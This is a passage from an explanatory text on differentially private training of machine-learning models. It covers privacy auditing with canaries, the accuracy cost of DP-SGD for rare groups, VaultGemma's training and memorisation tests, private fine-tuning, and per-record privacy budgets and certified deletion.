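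This is also why the onion effect doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the hospital deletes the 34-year-old's record and trains privately again, the other young patient with her disease has nobody similar left in the data, but the limit on how much his record can leak already allowed for that. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who may control all the other records, so someone who gets similar records deleted gains nothing beyond the stated limit. How much a record leaks below that limit can still change when other records are deleted. A small ε leaves little room for such changes, but with ε = 8 a record could become noticeably easier to identify without breaking the guarantee.

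Retraining also uses up privacy, because each released model reveals something about everyone in its training data. A patient who stays in the training set for two releases with ε = 2 each has a combined guarantee of ε = 4 against someone who compares them. A hospital that retrains after every deletion request has to plan its privacy budget for the whole series of releases.

The developer has to apply DP-SGD while the model trains. Abadi and colleagues explain that adding noise to the weights of a finished neural network fails because nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move those weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Clipping limits each record's effect at every training step. A developer whose ordinary model has memorised its data must therefore train a new one from the beginning with DP-SGD. Private fine-tuning of the old model protects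 only the fine-tuning data and, as *VaultGemma* notes, doesn't erase what the model memorised earlier.

### Auditing the guarantee

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, but it may be looser than necessary, or the code may not do what the proof assumes. Auditing approaches the true value from below, much as the NeurIPS competition did for unlearning. The auditor attacks the training procedure, and the attack bound turned round gives, ignoring δ,

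ε ≥ log(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

Suppose an auditor trains 500 models with a planted example, or canary, and 500 without it. An attack correctly flags 200 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second. Putting these rates, 40% and 2%, into the formula gives ε = 3.0. Because both rates are estimates, the auditor replaces them with cautious values at the edge of a 95% confidence range, roughly 36% and 3.7%, which lowers the result to about 2.3. If the developer claimed ε = 2, the code or the proof almost certainly contains a mistake. A result of 0.5 would be consistent with the claim but would not prove it.

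Canaries are weak evidence about real records, but they work well for auditing the privacy guarantee. The guarantee has to hold for every possible record, however strange, so the auditor can make the canary as strange as possible. Typical canaries are a picture with the wrong label or an input quite unlike the rest of the data.

Auditing this way takes many training runs. If an attack made no mistakes on 100 models with the canary and 100 without, the calculation above could not prove that ε is higher than about 3.3, because 100 trials can't show that an error rate is below about 4%. Nasr and colleagues need fewer runs because they use the fact that the noise in DP-SGD follows a bell curve. They estimate the curve from common outcomes and use it to infer how often rare ones occur, as someone can estimate how many people are over two metres tall from a modest sample of heights. This cuts the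 number of training runs from thousands to two, provided the auditor can watch every update. Their estimates nearly match the proven ε on ordinary data sets. Earlier audits had come close only with an artificial training set that was empty apart from the canary. They also found faults in private training code that earlier audits had missed. Mistakes in such code are typically in the clipping or the noise, and Near and Darais advise developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own.

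Auditing is harder when the auditor sees only the finished model. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) describes training 200 classifiers for each estimate, half of them with the target example, and notes that training more would give tighter results but take much more computation.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, need only one run because they plant many canaries at once.

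1. The auditor prepares, say, 5,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it joins the training set.
2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores every canary, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses. If training satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 88% for ε = 2.

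If 930 of 1,000 guesses were right, ε would have to be at least about 2.4. On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues showed that ε was at least 1.8 for training proven to have an ε of at most 4, and the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The gap between 1.8 and 4 may come more from the limits of auditing with a single run than from looseness in the proof. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a tighter one-run audit that adds up what the auditor observes about the canaries throughout training.

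For language models, canaries have to be unusual but still learnable. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generate them with a version of the model itself, set to choose unlikely words more often. They tested this mainly on models trained without differential privacy, fine-tuning a Google model with 12 billion weights on the Enron e-mails. They added 3,000 canaries and held out another 3,000 for comparison. A canary's score is how much fine-tuning raised its probability. These canaries were easier to detect than earlier designs when fine-tuning trained only a small adapter. Because they contain nobody's data, an auditor can also plant each one several times to measure how quickly protection fades for repeated text. Doing this with real e-mails would put people at risk.

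Audits give little support to developers who use a large ε and hope that the true value is much smaller. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the best existing audits come within about 30% of the proven ε in a range of settings, including some where the attacker sees only the finished model.

Modi and colleagues then propose a change to DP-SGD that discards suspicious-looking examples during training. The proven ε stays the same, but a broad set of existing audits finds almost no leakage, and the model is nearly as accurate as before. They suggest that either the new procedure is more private than anyone can prove, or the audits can no longer detect the leak because the filter removes the canaries they rely on. Canaries designed to get past the filter also leaked less than under plain DP-SGD. To check for an onion effect,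 they tested the ordinary examples that stayed in training and found none as exposed as a canary is under plain DP-SGD.

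## What differentially private training costs and what still leaks

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and adds noise, which weakens everything a model learns from single examples, including what it needs to recognise a rare disease. Models trained this way are less accurate, especially on rare kinds of example, and take far more computing to train.

Differentially private training loses more accuracy on harder tasks. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites experiments from 2017 in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives an accuracy of 39.2% with ε = 8, compared with about 90% for the best ordinary classifiers. Privacy accounts for only part of that gap, because the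 best ordinary classifiers are also larger and often train on extra pictures.

Newer training recipes recover some accuracy at the same ε. One averages the gradients of several altered copies of an image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, before clipping, so the copies count as one record. Another releases a running average of the weights, which smooths out some of the noise.

### Why accuracy requires some memorisation

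Feldman's explanation for the loss of accuracy begins with rare examples. A class such as "bird" consists of many subpopulations, for example different species photographed from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Many subpopulations will therefore appear only once in a training set.

Suppose the 34-year-old is the only patient of her kind in the hospital's data. If her kind makes up one patient in a billion, memorising her diagnosis won't help with future patients, because a similar one is very unlikely to come. If it makes up about one patient in n, another may well come, and the model will diagnose that patient correctly only if it memorised the first. One example isn't enough to tell which case applies, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise her diagnosis either way.

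Feldman calculates how much error a model adds by failing to fit rare examples, using 50,000 subpopulations, n = 50,000 training examples and ten classes. The subpopulations follow a Zipf distribution, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error on new data. A model that guesses their labels gets one in ten right by luck, so the total is about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. Even the best possible algorithm would have an error of about 15% in this setting.

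Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation directly. If a model can only guess the label of a unique example without training on it, then

Pr[right label after training on it] ≤ e^ε · Pr[right label without it] + δ

With ten equally likely classes, the second probability is 10%, so the limit is 27% for ε = 1 and 74% for ε = 2. From ε = 2.3 upwards, the formula sets no limit. The more exact bell-curve calculation for typical DP-SGD gives lower limits, about 22% for ε = 2 and 65% for ε = 8 (at δ = 10⁻⁵). Private training can therefore reduce accuracy on unique examples even with a fairly large ε.

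#### Rare groups lose most

Differentially private training reduces accuracy more for groups with less data or more variety. Feldman works out three cases with ten classes, in which training on an example can raise the chance of classifying it correctly by at most 50 percentage points. For unique examples, this limit is equivalent to an ε of about 1.8.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from limiting memorisation |
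|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a hospital's data combined the groups in the first two rows, the smaller group would lose more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one, even though every patient had the same ε. Feldman cites experiments in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found this effect in privately trained models. One remedy Feldman suggests is a looser ε for the groups that lose the most accuracy, but that would weaken protection for people whose records are often the easiest to identify.

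The theory has some experimental support. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts that study and earlier image experiments as confirmation, but says it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and proposes that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features.

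Feldman's result concerns memorising the labels of examples, so it doesn't show that a language model needs to store details such as a patient's phone number. It also assumes that the model can't work out the label from other data. The accuracy lost by preventing memorisation therefore falls as the training set grows, and it should also fall if the model has already learned about similar cases elsewhere.

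### Why private training needs large batches

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to a batch's summed gradients whatever the batch's size, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this remaining noise the noise-batch ratio and find that it largely determines how well a private model learns.

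Larger batches reduce the noise relative to the gradient, but they take more computing and help only up to a point. They include each record more often, which uses more of the privacy budget, so eventually the developer has to increase the added noise as fast as the batch size. DP-SGD also uses more memory than ordinary training because it needs each example's gradient separately, not just their sum.

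A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it among model size, batch size and number of training steps. To find the best division, McKenna and colleagues worked out scaling laws, which predict the loss of a large training run from the results of many smaller runs.

1. They trained versions of the language model BERT with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights, at 18 levels of noise and without noise, and recorded the loss throughout training.
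2. They fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio.
3. For a given amount of computing, they listed the possible combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps.
4. For each combination, they used a privacy accountant to calculate the noise needed for the chosen ε, and the fitted function to predict the loss.

With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for the best ordinary model. Ordinary models are usually advised to train on about 20 tokens per weight. A good private model with ε between 1 and 10 needs between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight.

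In differentially private training, more computation eventually stops reducing the loss, whereas in ordinary training it keeps helping even at extreme scales. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. Reducing it further requires data from more people or a larger ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

### VaultGemma

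Google applied these findings to VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it released in September 2025. Google trained the whole model with DP-SGD, which guarantees ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The largest differentially private language models at the start of that year had hundreds of millions of weights.

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, which was trained without differential privacy. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma*, the developers chose short sequences to free up computing for larger batches. They also refined the scaling laws, mainly by estimating the best learning rate for each set-up from seven runs. Their predicted loss was within 1% of the final result.

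Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, 64 times before every update of the weights. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or roughly four passes through the data and 53,000 tokens per weight. By the formula McKenna and colleagues use, that is about 3 × 10²³ operations. The same amount of computing could have trained an ordinary model of about 50 billion weights at 20 tokens per weight.

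The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for guessing assume equally likely options.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
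| HellaSwag (choosing the likely next event) | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This is slightly generous, because VaultGemma is well behind GPT-2 on two of the six tests used for both and barely better than guessing on the harder science questions. Its worst result against Gemma 3 is on general knowledge, which depends most on remembering individual facts.

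The loss of facts also leads to more false statements, because a private model writes something plausible where it failed to learn a fact. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked several models to write encyclopedia articles, split the articles into single claims and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many weights and was trained on the same mixture of data without differential privacy. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics did not exist when it was trained.

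VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training sequences and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed differences of up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some text in the same test. With no matches in about a million attempts, the true rate for such sequences is probably below about 3 in a million.

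Nobody appears to have released a larger or better language model trained privately from scratch since VaultGemma. Ramesh and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still used it to represent private pretraining. More computing might produce a better model. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for the batch size beyond which the benefits of a larger batch fade. For VaultGemma's data, ε and number of steps, the rule gives tens of millions of sequences, about a hundred times the batch Google used.

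### Text that occurs many times

A random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which models rarely memorise. In 2026, Diwan, Wang and Alabi gave VaultGemma a harder test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 sequences of 100 tokens that occur at least five times in The Pile, an open text collection. They excluded simple repetitions and chose sequences whose first 50 tokens have only one continuation anywhere in The Pile. The table shows how often each model reproduced the last 50 tokens.

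| Model | Exact, one attempt | At most 10% different, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

VaultGemma reproduced 30% fewer sequences than Gemma 2 2B. With a longer continuation of 75 tokens, VaultGemma's reproduction rate fell to 4.3%, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

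These results are consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee, because the guarantee covers one sequence at a time and weakens with every copy. By group privacy, five copies of a passage can make a model up to about 22,000 times as likely to reproduce it. That is still a tight limit for text that is hard to guess, since a chance of one in a billion would rise only to about 2 in 100,000. But with 13 copies, the formula no longer sets any limit. Five is only the minimum number of copies in The Pile, and VaultGemma's training data may have contained many more. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

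Text that exists only once on the web can also have weaker protection. Google sampled some documents up to seven times when it assembled the training data, though it sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times. Under the guarantee, each copy is a separate record with ε = 2, so seven copies have a combined ε of 14. A long document also fills several sequences, so a person named throughout it has a weaker guarantee than ε = 2. Google recommends a per-user guarantee wherever a developer can tell which data belong to which user.

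Diwan and colleagues did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they can't tell whether a passage the model fails to complete was ever in that data, or whether the model memorised a passage it completes or predicted it from general patterns. At least one success must come from memorisation, because the model completed a SHA-1 hash, a string of effectively random characters, from its first half. They also can't tell how many copies of a passage VaultGemma trained on, so the test can't check whether the model stays within the limit that group privacy sets.

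The comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of privacy either. Gemma 2 2B trained on the same mixture of data but is twice as large, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is the same size but trained on different data. VaultGemma is also a weaker model in general, and some of these passages may be easier for a better model to predict.

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of" followed by a common first name. In two cases, the answer contained details they could match to a real person. They say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation. A model that has learned how organisations form e-mail addresses can combine a common name with a known employer and be right by chance. A comparison with a model that had never seen the details would show how often that happens, but they don't report one.

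### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Most developers can't afford a training run like VaultGemma's. It is cheaper to take a model already trained on public data and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private data. The hospital could download an open language model and fine-tune it with DP-SGD on its discharge letters. The model has already learned English and a good deal of medicine, so it needs to learn much less from each letter.

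McKenna and colleagues cite many recent studies in which this worked well. Google is promoting it too. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues) presented a workflow for companies based on JAX Privacy, the software library behind VaultGemma. The noise can even help when there is very little data. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on 300 sentences from patient records kept more of its general language ability with DP-SGD than without, because the noise prevented overfitting.

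Learning new facts is harder. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles written after its original training data was collected, so the model had not already trained on the supposedly private text. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens. They then had the model write articles on some of the same topics. The table shows the percentage of its claims that were correct.

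| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by four to five points. Private fine-tuning raised it by 1.5 points at most, and with ε = 8 the articles on AI scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning, though this may be chance. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges, so the researchers also had five graduate students rate claims from 30 of the articles on AI. Among the articles that the checker had scored higher, the students judged that the source text supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of those from the private model with ε = 16. Private fine-tuning did not damage what the model had already learned.

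In another experiment, they trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε = 13 or less, it learned nothing even at 60 appearances per pass.

This seems to contradict the test of VaultGemma, which had an ε of 2 and still reproduced passages that may have occurred only a handful of times. The difference is probably the amount of data. The invented facts filled only a few hundred sequences, so each one was in a large share of the batches, and a small ε required noise that drowned out everything. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens allowed much less noise per example. The passages may also have occurred far more than five times in those data. A hospital with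 a few thousand letters is closer to the case of the invented facts, and should expect private fine-tuning to teach its model a style or a format but few facts.

#### Public data contain private matter

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2024 that calling a privately fine-tuned model private creates a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may still reproduce people's addresses from its pretraining text, and if the original developer published the pretrained weights, anyone can try to extract those addresses.

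Data can also be public without their owners having agreed to this use. Cyffers gives the example of an inventor's contact details in a patent, which were published so that people could ask about the patent. The inventor may reasonably object if a language model reproduces them in a targeted advertisement.

Cyffers adds that public pretraining can make research results look better than they are. Many studies pretrain on ImageNet or CIFAR-100 and then fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, which overlaps with both in content, so high accuracy may come from the public stage. If a private record also occurs in the public data, a correct calculation of ε has to include the public stage. The hospital's fine-tuning guarantee therefore gives a patient whose story was in a newspaper no protection against extraction of the newspaper's text.

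Public pretraining also favours very large models, which most people can't run on their own computers. Users may then have to send their private data to the company that runs the model, so they gain protection against outsiders but have to trust the company.

A developer can avoid the problem by starting from a privately pretrained model, which Google lists as one of VaultGemma's intended uses, but the starting model is then much weaker. The hospital's choice depends on whose data it is responsible for. If it only has to protect its own patients, privately fine-tuning an ordinary open model is enough.

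### Training with a very large ε

Another way to keep accuracy is to add so little noise that the proven privacy guarantee is meaningless, and rely on the noise to protect the data in practice. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr tested this in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* by comparing DP-SGD with five defences without proven guarantees, such as hiding the model's confidence or training the final model on synthetic images.

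All the models classified CIFAR-10 pictures with at least 88% accuracy. The researchers trained 64 models for each defence and attacked them with LiRA or an attack adapted to the defence. They measured the attacks' success only on 500 canaries, which were designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real pictures. For the five unproven defences, the attacks identified roughly 30% to 72% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

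The researchers tuned one DP-SGD model to 88% accuracy, with an ε above 3,000. The best of the unproven defences was slightly less accurate and leaked ten times as much. Another DP-SGD model reached 91% with an ε above 100 million, and every unproven defence with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Two of the five defences were slightly more accurate, at 92–93%, but leaked far more. DP-SGD also stopped giving reasonable protection when tuned to about 92%, which fits Feldman's argument that the last few points of accuracy depend on memorising rare examples.

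Clipping explains part of this result, because it limits how far any one example can move the model even when there is little noise. The noise also matters more than one might expect from ε. McKenna and colleagues found that the best number of tokens per weight at ε = 1,000 was closer to the value at ε = 1 than to the value without noise. They say that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but cite earlier work in which training with even larger values of ε stopped attackers from reconstructing training examples.

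Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the attacker has to pick the right answer from many. Cyffers illustrates this with randomised response, a survey method in which a person gives the true answer with some probability and otherwise a random wrong one. With two possible answers, ε = 1.1 lets people tell the truth 75% of the time. With 3,790 emoji to choose from, the same ε makes the answer wrong 99.92% of the time, and telling the truth 75% of the time takes an ε of about 9.3. Similarly, if an attacker would otherwise have one chance in a billion of guessing a random number in a patient's letter, private training with ε = 8 limits the attacker's chance to about 3 in a million, plus δ. An ε of 8 can therefore protect a random account number well but only weakly hide whether someone was a patient. It protects a diagnosis less well than an account number because there are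 fewer possible diagnoses. With an ε in the thousands, the formula sets no limit in any of these cases.

The case for a large ε therefore depends on attacks that people have already tried. Cyffers argues that protection measured this way is unlikely to last as attacks improve, whereas a proven limit holds whatever anyone later does with the model. The history of membership inference supports this, as CIFAR-10 classifiers that seemed safe against the loss attack turned out to leak once researchers had LiRA. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it and try each new attack on it.

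Aerni and colleagues reply that people accept similar risks elsewhere. People trust the encryption standard AES because it has withstood attack, though it has no proof of security either. But far fewer people have tried to break DP-SGD with a large ε than have tried to break AES. Aerni and colleagues used LiRA because they knew of no stronger attack on a finished DP-SGD model, and their attacker could not watch the training. Recent audits also give developers little reason to assume that DP-SGD's true leakage is always far below the proven limit.

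If a developer can't reach useful accuracy with a small ε, the CIFAR-10 results still give good reason to choose DP-SGD with a large ε over the five defences without privacy proofs. DP-SGD needed about as much computation as the most efficient of those defences. But the developer should describe the result as resistance to the attacks tested, and should not present an ε in the thousands as a privacy guarantee.

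## Extra protection for the vulnerable points alone

Differentially private training (DP-SGD) adds noise to protect every record, even though a few records usually carry most of the risk. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) found that when a classifier does not overfit, the records that leak are often outliers in their class. They suggest defending only those records, for example by adjusting the finished model's outputs. If only 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are easy to identify, noise strong enough to hide those 20 seems excessive for the other 980.

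### Many records already have a smaller ε

Developers calculate the ε they report for DP-SGD by assuming that every record's gradient reaches the clipping limit at every step. A shorter gradient changes the noisy sum less and so reveals less about the record. A record whose gradient stayed at half the limit throughout training would have roughly half the stated ε.

In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) calculated a separate ε for each training example. They measured the length of every example's gradient a few times per epoch and added up the resulting privacy loss. Rounding the lengths to the nearest hundredth of the clipping limit cut the time needed to calculate this loss for CIFAR-10 from over seven hours to under three seconds.

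Individual ε values on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, with a median of 6.7, and about 35% of the images had the worst-case value. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, the median was 0.43 and only about 3% of the images reached the worst case. The stated ε therefore describes a large part of the data when the task is hard, but mainly the outliers when it is easy.

The examples with the largest ε were also the ones the model fitted worst. On CIFAR-10, cats (the class with the lowest accuracy) had an average ε 44% higher than cars (the class with the highest accuracy). So at the hospital, the 34-year-old probably has the full stated ε, while routine patients have a smaller one. The calculation doesn't change the model, so it gives her no extra protection.

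A person's individual ε is also sensitive, because a high value reveals that their record is unusual. Yu and colleagues prove that a developer can tell each person their own value without weakening anyone else's guarantee. They published the average and several percentiles of these values after adding noise, with a privacy loss of ε = 0.1 and errors of about 1%.

A developer can use up the remaining privacy budget by training on each record until its own ε reaches the limit. In a test by Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (*Have it your way*, 2023), this raised accuracy on MNIST only from 93.3% to 93.6% at ε = 0.3. The records that stay in training longest are the ones the model already fits, so further training on them improves it little.

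### A separate budget for each record

Boenisch and colleagues' own method, individualised DP-SGD, lets the developer set each record's ε, or budget, in advance. The noise has to be the same for every record, because DP-SGD adds it to the sum of the whole batch. The developer can still vary how often a record joins a batch and how short to clip its gradient. *INO-SGD* (2026) gives the resulting limit on the privacy cost of record i over T steps as

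cost ≤ 2Tα · (qᵢCᵢ/σ)²

where qᵢ is the record's sampling rate, Cᵢ its clipping limit, σ the standard deviation of the noise and α a setting of the privacy accountant. Halving either qᵢ or Cᵢ cuts this cost to a quarter, which roughly halves ε. A program searches for the combination of noise and individual rates (or clipping limits) at which every group uses up its budget at the end of training.

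Boenisch and colleagues gave 34% of the examples a privacy budget (ε) of 1, 43% a budget of 2 and 23% a budget of 3. Ordinary DP-SGD would have to use ε = 1 for every example to stay within the strictest budget.

| Data set | ε = 1 for everyone | Budgets set by sampling rate | Budgets set by clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
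| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% |

The budgets also affected how well attacks worked. On CIFAR-10, LiRA had an AUC of 0.537 on the group with the stricter budget of 10 and 0.581 on the group with a budget of 20, where 0.5 is guessing.

These results are weaker evidence for protecting vulnerable points than they seem, because the researchers assigned the budgets at random. The gain in accuracy comes from loosening the budgets of two thirds of the examples. If the strict budgets went to outliers instead, the model would learn least from the rare cases it already handles worst. *INO-SGD* is meant to correct this kind of imbalance. Feldman's remedy for rare groups' lost accuracy was to loosen their ε, whereas someone acting on an audit would tighten it.

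### An example with 1,000 patients

An average is much simpler than a model and shows what each group gets. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the share of its patients who return within a month, as an estimate for similar patients elsewhere. It has 1,000 records and has flagged 20. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, give the squared error of such an estimate in the worst case as

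1/(4n) + 2/(nε)²

The first term comes from having only n patients, and the second from the noise.

With a uniform budget of ε = 0.1, the typical error (the square root of this figure) is 2.12 percentage points. With ε = 2 for everyone, it is 1.58 points, but the 20 flagged patients get the same weak guarantee as the rest.

With two budgets, the hospital gives the 20 flagged patients ε = 0.1 and the other 980 ε = 2. It computes a weighted average in which each flagged record counts a twentieth as much as an ordinary one, so the same noise gives that record an ε 20 times smaller. To compare the guarantees, suppose an attacker tries to work out from the published figure whether a particular patient returned, and accepts a 1% chance of wrongly identifying a patient who didn't. The middle columns give the attacker's highest possible chance of correctly identifying a patient who did.

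| Method | The 20 flagged patients | The other 980 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 for everyone | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.12 points |
| ε = 2 for everyone | 7.4% | 7.4% | 1.58 points |
| Two budgets | 1.1% | 7.4% | 1.60 points |
| Leave out the 20, ε = 2 for the rest | 1% | 7.4% | 1.60 points |

Using two budgets gives the flagged patients the strict guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy, but so does leaving them out. The 20 flagged records together count as much as one ordinary record, so the estimate hardly uses them. Cyffers and Ziani prove that with two budget levels, the better of the two simple methods (the strict budget for everyone, or dropping the strict records) has at most four times the squared error of the best weighted average. With many budget levels, the gap can be larger.

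Their proof covers only averages, and they note that nobody knows the best method even for linear regression. In a diagnostic model, the flagged patients may be the only examples of their disease, so leaving them out could harm future patients like them far more than the average shows.

### Deleting a record with a certificate

A developer could instead let the model learn from the flagged records without restriction and prepare to delete them later. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) calls a deletion method certified if it provably meets the usual definition of approximate unlearning, with a known ε and δ, for every data set and every record in it.

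Updated weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that someone was in the training data. Suppose one weight in the hospital's model applies only to the 34-year-old, and a model trained without her would set it to exactly zero. If an update shrinks the weight to 0.001, anyone who sees it can tell that she was in the data.

Guo and colleagues' method works for linear models with a convex loss, meaning a loss with a single lowest point.

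1. Before training, the developer draws a random number for each weight, multiplies it by the weight and adds the result to the loss. This shifts the finished weights in a random direction.
2. To delete a record, the developer computes the record's gradient and the Hessian, a table of how the loss on the remaining data curves in every direction. Together they show approximately where training would have ended without the record, and the developer moves the weights there in one jump, called a Newton step.
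3. The jump usually misses slightly. At the exact retrained weights, the gradient over the remaining data would be zero, so whatever gradient is left measures the miss.
4. The random shift from step 1 hides this leftover, because a slightly different random draw would have produced the same weights.

For linear regression, the jump lands exactly on the weights that retraining without the record would give, so the developer needs no noise. For other models, the leftover is at most 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of records, C limits the size of one record's gradient, γ limits how fast the loss's curvature changes, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with 1,000 records and λ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.1. A single record's gradient can be as large as 1, so hiding the leftover takes roughly a tenth of the noise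 needed to hide the record.

#### How many deletions the certificate covers

The leftovers of successive deletions add up, but the developer fixes the noise before training. In the logistic regression example, noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 covers five deletions at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. A sixth would take ε above 1, so the hospital would have to retrain before finishing its list of 20. Deleting several records in one step takes less computing, but the worst-case leftover then grows with the square of the number of records.

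These are worst-case figures. Guo and colleagues also give a limit calculated from the actual data, which is usually much smaller. But this limit depends on how far the deletion moves the weights, so deleting outliers will tend to use up the allowance fastest.

Deletion capacity is the largest number of records a developer can delete under a certificate while keeping the model's extra error on new data below a chosen limit. The simplest certified method is to train with differential privacy and leave the model unchanged when someone requests deletion, since it never depended much on any one record. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) works out how many deletions this allows, and the number is smaller for models with more weights.

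Updating the model allows more deletions. Under the best earlier guarantee, the number of records that could be deleted fell in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights, so a model with 16 times as many weights could forget half as many records. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) proves a guarantee in which that number does not shrink as weights are added. The result applies to deleted records that resemble the rest of the data, and many records on an audit list do not.

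#### Deep networks and language models

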